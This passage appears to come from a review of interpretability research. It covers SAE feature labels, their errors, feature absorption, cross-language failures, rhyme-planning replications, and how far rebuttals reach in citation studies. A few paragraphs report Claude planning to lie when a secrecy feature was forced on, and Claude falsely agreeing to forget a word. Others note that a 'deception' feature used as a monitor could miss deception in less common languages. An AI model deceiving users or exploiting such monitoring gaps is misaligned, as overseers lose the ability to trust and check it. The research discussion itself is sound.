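Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activations of 512 neurons as combinations of 4,096 features, and trained other SAEs with up to 131,072 features. They took no position on whether a model is really made of such features or they are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

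The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues set it to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They also had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 passages that activated the feature fitted its label. Nearly all the passages with strong activations fitted, while weak activations also came from passages about other landmarks. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its label.

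Some of the labels came from careful work by hand. One feature activated on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program but not on the same error in an English sentence, so Templeton and colleagues considered the label "typing errors in code". It also activated on division by zero and invalid inputs, so they settled on "code error". Raising its activation made the model report an error in a correct program, and lowering it on a faulty program made the model give the output the program would have produced without the fault. These tests are much better evidence than a list of top examples, though the researchers still noted that other features probably represent other kinds of error.

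"Scaling Monosemanticity" is more careful about features with safety-related labels, such as deception, secrecy and power-seeking. It warns against reading much into their existence, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". Setting the secrecy feature to five times its maximum made Claude plan to lie to a user. This shows that the feature can produce deception when a researcher forces it on, but not that it is active when Claude deceives someone without intervention. The paper explicitly says it does not show that any feature is useful for safety.

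The name "treacherous turns" shows why the warning was needed. In writing about AI risk, a treacherous turn is when an AI that cooperated while weak turns against people once it is strong. The published examples for this feature include a company that changes its behaviour after an acquisition, websites that add advertising once they dominate a market, and a prosecutor who goes back on a promise. "Betrayal after gaining the upper hand" would describe these examples equally well without suggesting anything about AI.

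Templeton and colleagues say automatic labels gave each feature "a kind of helpful 'variable name'". This is the use of names McDermott complained about, since a reader who sees only the name cannot tell how well the examples support it.

### Errors that a high score can hide

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose OpenAI labels had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label. The researchers put these in sentences and checked whether the labelled neuron activated. They also collected phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

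The neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday, did not activate on Thursday in another, and activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues call the 64% figure precision and the 50% figure recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. The terms were reversed for the lamp unit described earlier, because the unit was supposed to detect lamps.

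They also explain how a poor label can score well. OpenAI's test used ten passages, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in 1,000 does, the probability of that is

1 − 0.999<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.5%

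So a label that is wrong about half of what it covers would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

The 50% figure may make the labels look somewhat worse than they are, since Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Templeton and colleagues argue that very weak activations mean little, because strong ones have the most influence on the model. This objection does not apply to the other figure, because the neurons failed to activate at all on more than a third of the phrases that fitted their labels.

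Huang and colleagues then tested whether labels identify neurons the model uses. In one task, they patched neurons' activity from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is", which should change GPT-2 XL's answer from 2024 to 2001 if those neurons represent the year. On most tasks, choosing neurons by the score of a relevant label worked no better than choosing them at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activity matched the relevant words worked much better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that matched best accounted for 80% of the effect.

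This result is a stronger objection to using the labels to decide which neurons to edit than to the labels themselves, because OpenAI had said that they did not describe a neuron's effects. An SAE feature's activity can also be a poor guide to its effects. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared the ten most active features with the ten whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento". Only three features were on both lists. They called this example "somewhat cherry-picked" because its features were unusually easy to interpret, but that should have made activity a better guide.

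### Features that change with the dictionary

Bricken and colleagues had moved from neurons to features hoping to find better units to label, and the features did turn out easier to describe. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that a model could predict activations from labels significantly better for the features. Researchers later questioned whether features are stable enough for a label to keep its meaning across SAEs.

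In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found real cases of the problem illustrated by "short" in the two-entry example and called it feature absorption. An SAE would contain a feature that seemed to represent words beginning with a certain letter, but it didn't activate on some of those words because a more specific feature activated instead. The label looks right on the top examples, but a reader can't use it to predict the exceptions.

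Leask and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. Others were only finer versions of features it already had. They also trained a second SAE on the directions a first one had found. It split many of them into parts, so the features of a large SAE are not basic units either. A feature for Einstein, for instance, separated into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

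In the two-entry example, an SAE with room for only *A* and *B* would use both for "short". Feature *A* would then be active on every word beginning with "s", so the label that was wrong in the larger SAE would be right in the smaller one. Templeton and colleagues saw a similar effect in Claude, where one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the next size and eleven in the largest. A label that is right for a feature in one SAE may therefore be wrong for a similar feature in another.

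Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, then ran the usual labelling and scoring. In many settings the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. This can happen because even a random network carries information about which token it has received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned, even though the labels can be true. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a standard control. A random network seems unlikely, however, to produce a feature like "code error", which distinguishes a misspelt variable from the same misspelling in ordinary prose.

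The most influential criticism came from researchers who had built SAEs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly when they used the model's ordinary activations, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features generalised less well, and training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority, though Google DeepMind released a new set of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, later that year.

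Absorption may explain part of the gap. In the two-entry example, a probe along (1, 0) gives 3 for both "silver" and "short", while feature *A* gives 3 for "silver" and 0 for "short".

Defenders of SAEs can accept that result and still find them useful. A probe needs labelled examples of something the researcher already has in mind, whereas an SAE can turn up something nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely agreed. They found an active feature for internal conflict, which they had not expected, and strengthening it made Claude say that it could not forget the word. They also built simple directions from the few examples they had used to find certain features, but they could not interpret these directions, and in most cases steering with them failed. More generally, Peng and colleagues recommended in 2025 using SAEs to discover unknown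 concepts but not to act on known ones. On this view, a label such as "deception feature" is a hypothesis to test, though someone who wants to monitor a model may take it as more than that.

### Coffee, coffins and Morocco

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to repeat Anthropic's main experiments. Their SAEs came from a public set with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

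The researchers confirmed the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee in English, German and Japanese, and activated more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but completed it with coffee when the researchers strengthened the feature. Features for sadness, lists and hypothetical statements also behaved consistently with their labels.

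Other labels did not match what their features responded to. In layer 29, a feature labelled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin", because it responds to the token "coff". Another, labelled as about Morocco, also activated on "morsel" and "morals". A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" responded to the exposure setting on a camera. A feature labelled as about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

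The coffin result seems better explained by a wrong label on an orderly feature, though Ronge and colleagues see it as evidence against the claim that SAEs find human concepts. When they suppressed this feature during a sentence about a funeral, the model replaced "coffin" with words like "casket", as expected of a feature for "coff". The label "the token 'coff'" would predict both the activations and the effect of steering. Relabeling does not work for the climate feature, because no short description is likely to fit something that is active almost everywhere.

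They also tested five coffee features in layer 18 with slightly different labels, such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". For each feature they chose ten words or phrases that should fit its label best. The intended feature responded most strongly in only two of the five groups. A researcher who chose among these features by label would often have chosen the wrong one. In another test, the feature about "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own.

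Steering was also sometimes unreliable. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only further strengthening produced tennis.

These examples show that serious errors are easy to find. They can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because Ronge and colleagues chose the features by hand. Their SAEs were also roughly a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and their labels came from a different model. Anthropic's researchers had already become more cautious about labels. According to Ronge and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues treated automatic labels as hypotheses in a 2024 study of steering, and warned that a feature labelled as being about discrimination may change how biased a model's output is, but not in a predictable direction.

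### The same sentence in another script

Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on sentences about the bridge in several languages and scripts. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested how well the labels of other features still fit when the language changes. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word.

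Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and ran them through Gemma-3-27B, a model with 62 layers. The features came from Gemma Scope 2, with labels by Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders". The table shows how often those features failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence:

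| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on the Serbian sentences about four times as often as on the reworded English ones. Karne chose features that had already responded to the sentence in English and Russian, which accounts for part of this difference, and describes the gaps between languages as upper bounds. This selection does not inflate the difference between the two Serbian alphabets. The features failed to activate on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, although the words and their meaning are identical. Karne suggests that this is because Serbian Cyrillic was rare in the training data.

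The labels played only a small part in the test. Karne used them to exclude features for surface details such as spelling, and leaving those features in made no significant difference. The failures therefore come from the features, and labels written by a better model would not remove them. The label "Olympic athletes" may correctly describe what a feature responds to in English, but a reader could not tell from it that the feature may miss an Olympic skier in Serbian. Similarly, someone who monitored a model with a feature labelled "deception" could miss deception in a less common language. Karne did not check whether a more general feature responds when the labelled one does not, which would make the loss less serious.

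### Planning a rhyme

A label can also be wrong about when a feature affects the output. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ends the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and switching on a feature for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads the activations at one layer and learns to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers from that layer onwards.

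Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the experiment on seven combinations of four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and six public transcoders. As in Claude, steering worked at only one position in each combination, but that position was the last token of the prompt, or in one case the token before it, right next to where the rhyme was due. Steering at the line break had no effect. The new word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

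A single effective position is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Random features also had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, though it was much smaller, because a change there has the most direct route to the next word. When Jacopin steered at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the line began with the injected word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing all the model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

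Jacopin therefore reproduced the pattern of the original effect but did not find the planning features. Jacopin used far smaller models than Claude and a different method of finding features. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a particular completion, whereas Jacopin searched for features whose output directions point towards rhyming words. This search favours features that write a word immediately and could overlook ones that prepare for it. The replacement experiment does not depend on any choice of features, so it is better evidence that these small models do not plan at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges with scale.

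Jacopin therefore calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation. It means that the label "planned word" describes a feature at a particular position in a particular model. A feature that promotes "green" may be part of a plan at the line break in Claude, but in a small model it may only make "green" the next word.

### How labels travel

Many researchers now get their labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, their top examples and automatic labels for many open models. Ronge and colleagues used it, as did Karne. It saves a great deal of work, since few people have the resources to train SAEs and label hundreds of thousands of features themselves. But one mistaken label can reach everyone who looks up that feature.

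The database can hold more than one label for a feature. For one feature in Gemma, Claude Sonnet wrote "Olympic athletes" and Gemini Flash Lite wrote "Olympic athletes and comebacks". A researcher may copy either one into a paper. If someone changed the label of the coffin feature to "the token 'coff'", visitors to the database would see the correction, but a paper that had already printed "references to coffee" would not change. A reader could discover the correction only if the paper gave the feature's number and named its SAE, as Ronge and colleagues and Karne do, and the reader looked the feature up again. Nobody appears to have measured how often corrections reach papers this way.

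A newer way of writing labels may make some of the old ones obsolete. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, in which one model, the activation verbaliser, describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Neuronpedia has begun to offer labels made by giving a feature's direction to a verbaliser. It warns that the method is unscientific, because verbalisers learn from whole activations, not single features.

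A label written by a verbaliser does not have to come from a list of top examples, which could help with features in the middle of a network, whose role may not be visible in the words that activate them. But a verbaliser normally describes everything in an activation, including the many other features active at the same time, and its description may be harder to check than a label shown with its examples.

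An early comparison gives little reason to expect better labels from verbalisers. For 40 features in Gemma-3-27B, one researcher had a model write labels either from the top five examples or from a verbaliser's descriptions of the activations on those examples. Another model then tried to use each label to pick out further passages that activate the feature, and it did little better than chance with either kind. For one feature, the label from the examples was about Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods, and the label from the descriptions was about online selling in general. The three strongest examples mentioned Redbubble, but the fourth came from a shop that sells honey, which fits only the broader label. Neither label covers the seventh example, a software release note, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit.

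## How often rebuttals reach those who cite the original claim

Of four later papers on knowledge neurons discussed above, only the one by Chen and colleagues cites the challenges by Hase and Niu. Four papers are too few to show whether citing the challenges is more common than leaving them out. Researchers who counted such citations on a larger scale in fisheries science, psychology, economics and medicine mostly found that later papers that cite the original leave out the challenge. They disagree about whether a challenge makes people cite the original less.

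### Calculating reach

The reach of a challenge is the share of papers citing the original claim, once the challenge is out, that cite the challenge as well:

reach = (later papers that cite both) / (later papers that cite the original)

Suppose 400 papers cite the paper that named the "plural head", 250 from before another team published a challenge and 150 from afterwards. Of the 40 papers that cite the challenge, 30 also cite the original and ten only use the challenge's method. The challenge's reach is therefore 30 of the 150 later papers, or 20%.

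Dividing the challenge's 40 citations by the original's 400 gives 10%, which is too low because 250 of the 400 papers citing the original appeared before the challenge. Counting only the later papers gives 40/150, or 27%, which is too high because ten of the 40 papers citing the challenge don't mention the original. But 27% is a useful upper bound, since the number of papers that cite both cannot exceed the number that cite the challenge.

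Reach counts all citations of the original equally, although papers cite it for different reasons. Suppose that 60 of the 150 later papers rely on the claim that the head supplies the plural, while the other 90 borrow the code or criticise the claim on other grounds. Someone would have to read all 150 to identify those 60. If 24 of the 60 cite the challenge, its reach is 40% among the papers for which the challenge matters most.

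Reach also leaves out authors who decide not to cite the original because a challenge persuaded them. Suppose 100 authors plan to cite the original and 20 of them read the challenge. Fifteen of those 20 then decide not to cite the original, and the other five cite both papers. Reach is 5/85, or 6%, although 20% of the authors read the challenge. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, said this is normal in their field, where people ignore a discredited paper and so have no reason to cite the rebuttal. Low reach is therefore more worrying if the original is still cited as often as before.

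### Rebuttals in fisheries science

In 2011, Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington examined seven prominent fisheries papers from *Nature* and *Science*, along with 24 rebuttals. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* gives totals of 2,982 citations for the originals and 323 for the rebuttals, which is about 9 to 1 overall and about 32 to 1 per paper. The researchers reported 17 to 1, using average citations per year. There is good reason not to rely on any of these ratios, since they differ so much despite coming from the same data.

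Banobi and colleagues also classified how later papers used the originals. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's summary, only 5% of the nearly 3,000 citations were critical. Authors who cited no rebuttal accepted the original, while those who cited one were generally neutral about the original. A few cited a rebuttal as though it agreed with the original, so citing both papers does not guarantee that an author understood the dispute. The originals were cited no less often after the rebuttals appeared.

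Rebuttals did better outside *Nature* and *Science*. Those in the two journals averaged 1.7 pages, compared with 7.2 elsewhere, so they had less room for their arguments. Specialist journals may also be more likely to reach the people who work on the problem.

Papers that attract a rebuttal are unusually prominent, so a citation gap between originals and rebuttals does not by itself show that people ignore rebuttals. *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?* (Coupé, Logchies and Reed, 2024) counted citations of 428 economics replications, which are studies that repeat earlier work to check it. From the year each replication appeared, the replications averaged 3.19 citations a year and the originals averaged 35.11, so the originals' head start cannot explain the gap. The study then compared 395 of the replications with ordinary papers from the same year that cited the same original. The replications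 averaged 3.39 citations a year, and the ordinary papers averaged 4.3 or 2.17, depending on whether the study used the mean or the median of each comparison group. The replications were therefore cited roughly as often as other papers on the same subject, and the gap arose because the originals were cited unusually often.

### What later papers take from a disputed one

In a controversial 2006 fisheries paper, Boris Worm and others argued that the loss of marine species reduces the benefits people get from the ocean. They also extended a trend line to project that all species fished at the time would collapse by 2048. The press release emphasised that date, and ten rebuttals followed. Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, read 664 papers that cite the 2006 paper to see what each had taken from it.

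Of the 664 works that cited the paper, 73 (11%) mentioned the 2048 projection, while 39% cited the paper for the collapse of fisheries in general and 40% for the link between biodiversity and the benefits of ecosystems. So at most 73 could have repeated the disputed claim without citing a rebuttal.

The projection was most common among authors who were probably furthest from the debate. It appeared in 28% of single-author papers but only 2% of those with ten or more authors, and in 18% of papers from journals in areas such as business, religion and nutrition. The 2006 team mentioned it in just one of the 55 later papers in which they cited their own work. Branch infers that people who knew about the controversy avoided the projection. He did not measure what anyone knew, and he had written one of the rebuttals himself, but the 2006 team's own citations fit his explanation well.

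He also found that the date appeared four times as often in sentences citing the paper as in the paper itself, and he suspects the press release is the reason. The difference is weak evidence for this, because sentences that cite a paper usually repeat a main result, while most of the paper covers methods and details.

Likewise, a paper that credits induction heads with few-shot learning needs to cite Yin and Steinhardt's experiments on the subject, but one that cites Olsson and colleagues only for how a model copies repeated text can safely omit them.

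### Reach in psychology and economics

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, came closest to measuring reach as defined here. They chose four psychological effects that had failed to appear in replications with 23 to 211 times as many participants as the original studies. One was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for the next task. They read 604 papers, skipping those from the year of each replication, which might have been written too early to cite it.

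Reach for the 1998 experiment on ego depletion was 20% in 2017 and 18% in 2019. For a 1988 experiment on whether facial expressions affect emotions, it rose from 13% to 41% over the same period. For two experiments on priming, in which a glimpse of a flag or money is supposed to change people's attitudes, it did not exceed 50% in any year.

But for a 2014 experiment on ego depletion, reach was over 88%. The large replication copied this experiment's procedure, and the 2014 paper had only 36 citations, so many of the people citing it were probably writing about the replication. The same challenge had a reach of about 20% or nearly 90%, depending on which paper is used as the original. Researchers studying induction heads would similarly have to choose between the 2021 paper that described the circuit and the 2022 paper that made the larger claim.

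Citation totals can also overstate a rebuttal's reach, as the priming experiments show. The project that replicated them covered 13 experiments and had 316 citations, compared with 54 for the flag experiment. Only 15 of the 316 citing papers also cited the flag experiment. A paper that challenges a label in interpretability could likewise collect many citations for its method or for an unrelated result.

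Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 papers that cited a replication and still cited the original favourably, and 31 of these gave a reason. Among all the papers that defended an original, the usual reason was that the replication had used a different method or different conditions. Such a defence may be right, and stating it lets readers judge for themselves.

Other studies of psychology found that rebuttals reached even fewer of those citing the original claim. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 articles from 2008 and found that under 3% of the papers citing them also cited the 2015 replication attempt. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) found that 12% of later citations of 34 papers in psychology, economics and general science that had failed to replicate acknowledged the failure.

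Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Von Hippel's figure covers successful replications as well as failures, and researchers have less need to mention a success. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read the text and, for psychology, accepted a mention of any failed replication, not just the one in their data. The 2015 replications were also part of one large project, so someone searching for work on a specific effect could easily have missed them.

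Lack of awareness is a poor explanation for some of the failures to cite rebuttals in economics. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, examined all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020, each disputing an earlier paper in the journal. After publication, the comments received on average 14% as many citations as the originals, so on average at most 14% of the papers citing an original could also have cited the comment. In three journals where one would expect careful citation, the share was somewhat higher, with 41 of 205 references to the originals (20%) accompanied by a reference to the comment.

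Researchers whose papers were disputed also rarely cited the comments. They later cited their own originals in 190 papers, and only 22 of those (12%) also cited the comment. Many of them certainly knew about the criticism, because they had published replies to 37 of the 56 comments. They may have thought it unimportant. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed both sides, commenters were much more likely than original authors to think that people should cite the original and the comment together. Ankel-Peters and colleagues also judged the comments themselves, and the ratio remained low for those they considered worth citing.

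### Whether the original loses citations

The low reach of rebuttals would matter less if readers stopped citing a claim once it was challenged. Several teams have looked for a decline in citations, using different comparisons. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, used 95 replications from the same 2015 project that von Hippel used. Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, matched as many of 204 economics papers as they could with papers of the same age and field that nobody had replicated. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, had the largest set of failed replications and compared each paper's citations with the trend before its replication.

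| Study | Papers followed | Change in citations after a failure or criticism |
|---|---|---|
| von Hippel | 98 in psychology | 5–9% fewer than after a success, not statistically significant |
| Schafmeister | 95 in psychology | Little evidence of any change |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 in three areas | No significant change |
| Coupé and Reed | Up to 142 in economics with close matches | No evidence of a decline |
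| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | 56 disputes in economics | More citations per year afterwards in 46 |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 in psychology | 14% fewer than expected, with the gap growing over time |

Coupé and Reed's comparison works in two steps. For each replicated paper, they subtract the citations of its matches from its own, which removes the normal rise and fall of papers in that field. Then they compare papers that failed with papers that passed or had mixed results:

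effect of failure = (failed − their matches) − (others − their matches)

Suppose a paper that failed to replicate gets eight citations a year and its matched papers get seven, while a paper that replicated successfully gets nine and its matched papers get eight. The effect is then (8 − 7) − (9 − 8) = 0. Matched papers are a better control than the original's own citation history, but close matches are hard to find for famous papers. Under the strictest matching rule, half of the remaining replicated papers had six citations or fewer before the replication, so the result may not hold for papers as prominent as those that named knowledge neurons or induction heads.

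Clark and colleagues had no outside comparison group. Psychologists became more sceptical of small experiments during the 2010s, so papers like these might have lost citations even without a replication, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The decline of 5–9% in the study of 98 papers was not significant, but it may still be real, and it is not very far from 14%. The results are compatible with a small, gradual loss in psychology and little or none in economics. On any of these estimates, the original paper keeps most of its citations.

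Evidence on retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, is more divided. Coupé and Reed report that in two earlier studies, retracted biomedical papers received 65% and 69% fewer citations a year than similar papers. But according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, a 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd and colleagues found almost no effect. They followed 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and attached some other warning to 79, leaving 70 unmarked. Citations rose and fell in much the same way whether or not a paper was marked, peaking 45 to 65 months after publication.

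The journals had taken an average of five years to act, by which time citations had usually peaked. The 70 unmarked papers are also an odd comparison group, because the same critics had raised concerns about all 172 papers in 2019. If other researchers had become wary of everything this author wrote, both groups would have lost citations, and comparing them would not have revealed the drop. Studd and colleagues think their results generalise because the papers appeared in 65 journals, but Jodi Schneider, who studies retraction, is less convinced.

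Challenges to interpretability labels are more like the comments published on economics papers than like retractions, because no journal has declared the original results unreliable and most of the challenges dispute only part of the claim.

### Citations of interpretability research

Nobody appears to have measured how often rebuttals reach those who cite the original claim for any of the six kinds of label, and public citation counts are too inconsistent to give even an upper limit. Awesome LLM Papers, an undated online list, gives 62 citations for Olsson and colleagues, 87 for Dai and colleagues and 165 for Meng and colleagues. NLP-KG, another undated index, gives 584 for Meng and colleagues, about 3.5 times as many. Comparing an original paper's count from one index with its challenge's count from the other would therefore give an unreliable ratio.

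The original papers remain prominent. In March 2026, the research service Paper Digest ranked Dai and colleagues ninth among the most influential papers from ACL 2022, a leading conference on language processing. It ranked Meng and colleagues tenth for NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference. The ranks do not show why people cite these papers. Someone may cite Meng and colleagues for the claim that certain layers store facts, or only for their editing method, ROME. Reading the citing sentences, as Branch did, would distinguish these reasons.

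In *From Insights to Actions*, the largest study of how people use interpretability research, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured the field's influence using a network of 185,384 papers. The network started with papers published at two language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. A classifier assigned the added papers to research areas. Most citations of interpretability and analysis work came from papers in other areas.

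If Branch's explanation also applies here, outdated claims are most likely to persist in those outside papers, because their authors are less likely to have followed the dispute. But these mentions may do little harm. Mosbach and colleagues found that highly influential papers from other areas cite interpretability findings without being driven by them. A translation paper's results would probably still hold even if its introduction made a wrong claim about induction heads.

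Their survey of 138 people is more concerning. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 65% said the field had changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do, and 59% said it had helped them explain their own results. An outdated label matters more in an explanation of results than in a list of related work. Some respondents came from the researchers' own networks, so they may be more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

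Reach would not be difficult to measure for these labels. A researcher would need a dated list of the papers that cite the original and a list of those that cite the challenge, and could then count the papers that appear on both. Mosbach and colleagues have published their data, but the conference papers in it stop in 2023, too early to show much of the response to Hase's challenge of that year or Niu's of 2024.

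*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) shows how to build such a network from the papers themselves. Software extracted 8,473 references from 180 of 181 papers about drawing conclusions from tables. The researchers matched these references against the titles of the 181 papers, then added 40 links that the software had missed, about 4% of the final 999. In a study of how far rebuttals reach, a missing link could make an author seem to have ignored a challenge they had cited.

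The purpose was to test whether papers that use different names for the same task overlook one another. Papers could also overlook a challenge that renames a component. For example, a search for "negative name mover" might not find the work on copy suppression, although both names refer to the same head.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned papers unrelated to neural networks, while narrower searches missed relevant papers that did not use the phrase. Starting from citations would avoid this problem, but it would still miss papers that discuss "induction heads" without citing a source, which becomes more common as a term grows familiar.

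Blog posts would also need special treatment. Huben's and Roger's objections to CCS appeared as forum posts, which a citation index may not include. Their measured reach would then be zero, however many people had read them. Barez and colleagues cite blog posts and preprints alongside reviewed papers, marking the posts and preprints in green and noting that the color does not mean they are less reliable.

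The figures from psychology and economics suggest that most challenges in interpretability probably reach fewer than half of those who cite the original claim. The share might be higher, because the field is young and critics often send drafts to the people they criticise, as several did in the disputes over truth directions and patching. But sending drafts informs only the original authors, and the economics study found that authors who know about a criticism often do not cite it.

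### Readers who leave no citations

Many people learn a label from a course, a summary or software and never write a paper, so citation indexes don't count them. A course chapter from the Bau Lab introduces induction heads through their role in in-context learning. A student who starts there could easily remember that connection but not the later challenge to it.

Short summaries tend to lose qualifications, even those made in the original paper rather than in a later rebuttal. In their abstract, Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models and as correlational for larger models with feed-forward layers. One online summary of their paper opens without this distinction, referring to "strong evidence that these circuits are a primary mechanism" for in-context learning in transformers.

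Other summaries are more careful. Envisioning's glossary entry *Knowledge Neurons* (September 2026) accurately describes the neurons as "proposed as the storage sites of specific facts". It also says that editing them can update or erase what a model recalls, but such edits often failed in later tests.

News stories can repeat a claim after its author's view has changed. In 2009, Worm joined many of his critics in a paper that expected some of the fisheries to recover. A newspaper story the next year still predicted that people would eat fish stocks to extinction by 2050. Banobi and colleagues, quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen, complained that the story mentioned neither the joint paper nor any of 11 rebuttals. In software, labels can spread with even less context, since a feature's name may appear on a screen or in a monitoring rule without a reference. Nobody appears to have traced how often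 such names end up in policy documents.

Corrections can also spread without citations. Von Hippel writes in *When Does Science Self-Correct?* that the failed replications of 2015 led a growing number of psychology journals to require researchers to state their hypotheses in advance, use large enough samples and publish their data. Similarly, an interpretability researcher may adopt a control experiment that became standard because of a challenge, but not cite the challenge.

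Readers of a survey can come across a warning they would not have looked for. Barez and colleagues put common misconceptions in red boxes, with titles such as "The Probe Causality Problem", so a reader who wants only an introduction to probes also sees the main warning about them.

Sometimes the correction appears right beside the claim. In May 2021, a user of the forum LessWrong shared the new preprint *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* in a post with the same title, calling it probably the most exciting machine-learning paper they had read that year. After another user commented sceptically, the original poster added "Maybe not" and told readers that the doubts were reasonable. Anyone who found the paper through that post would have seen the disagreement immediately, but citation counts would not include it.

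## Why some labels were revised and others were not

A new name largely replaced the old one for the same component in only one of the six cases. The head L10H7, originally called a "negative name mover", became known for copy suppression. Researchers kept the other names, though some changed what they meant by them. The early named neurons have two rows in this table because that case covers two labels.

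| Label | Component | What the challenge disputed | Outcome | Main challengers | Replacement name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Neuron | That its response identifies an object | Narrowed to its strongest responses | Gale and colleagues | None |
| Sentiment neuron | Neuron | That it holds almost all the sentiment information | Split: it tracks sentiment, but so do other neurons | Donnelly and Roegiest | None; later work on other models found a "sentiment direction" |
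| Knowledge neuron | Neuron | That a few neurons store a fact | Split: they affect answers, but storage doesn't follow. Later narrowed to particular phrasings | Hase, Niu, Chen and their colleagues | "Token expression patterns", "query localization" |
| Induction head | Attention head | That it performs most in-context learning in large models | Split between two meanings of in-context learning | Yin and Steinhardt | "Function-vector head", for other heads that matter more in few-shot learning |
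| Negative name mover | Attention head | That its role concerns names | Widened to nearly all tokens | McDougall and colleagues, including an author of the original paper | "Copy suppression" |
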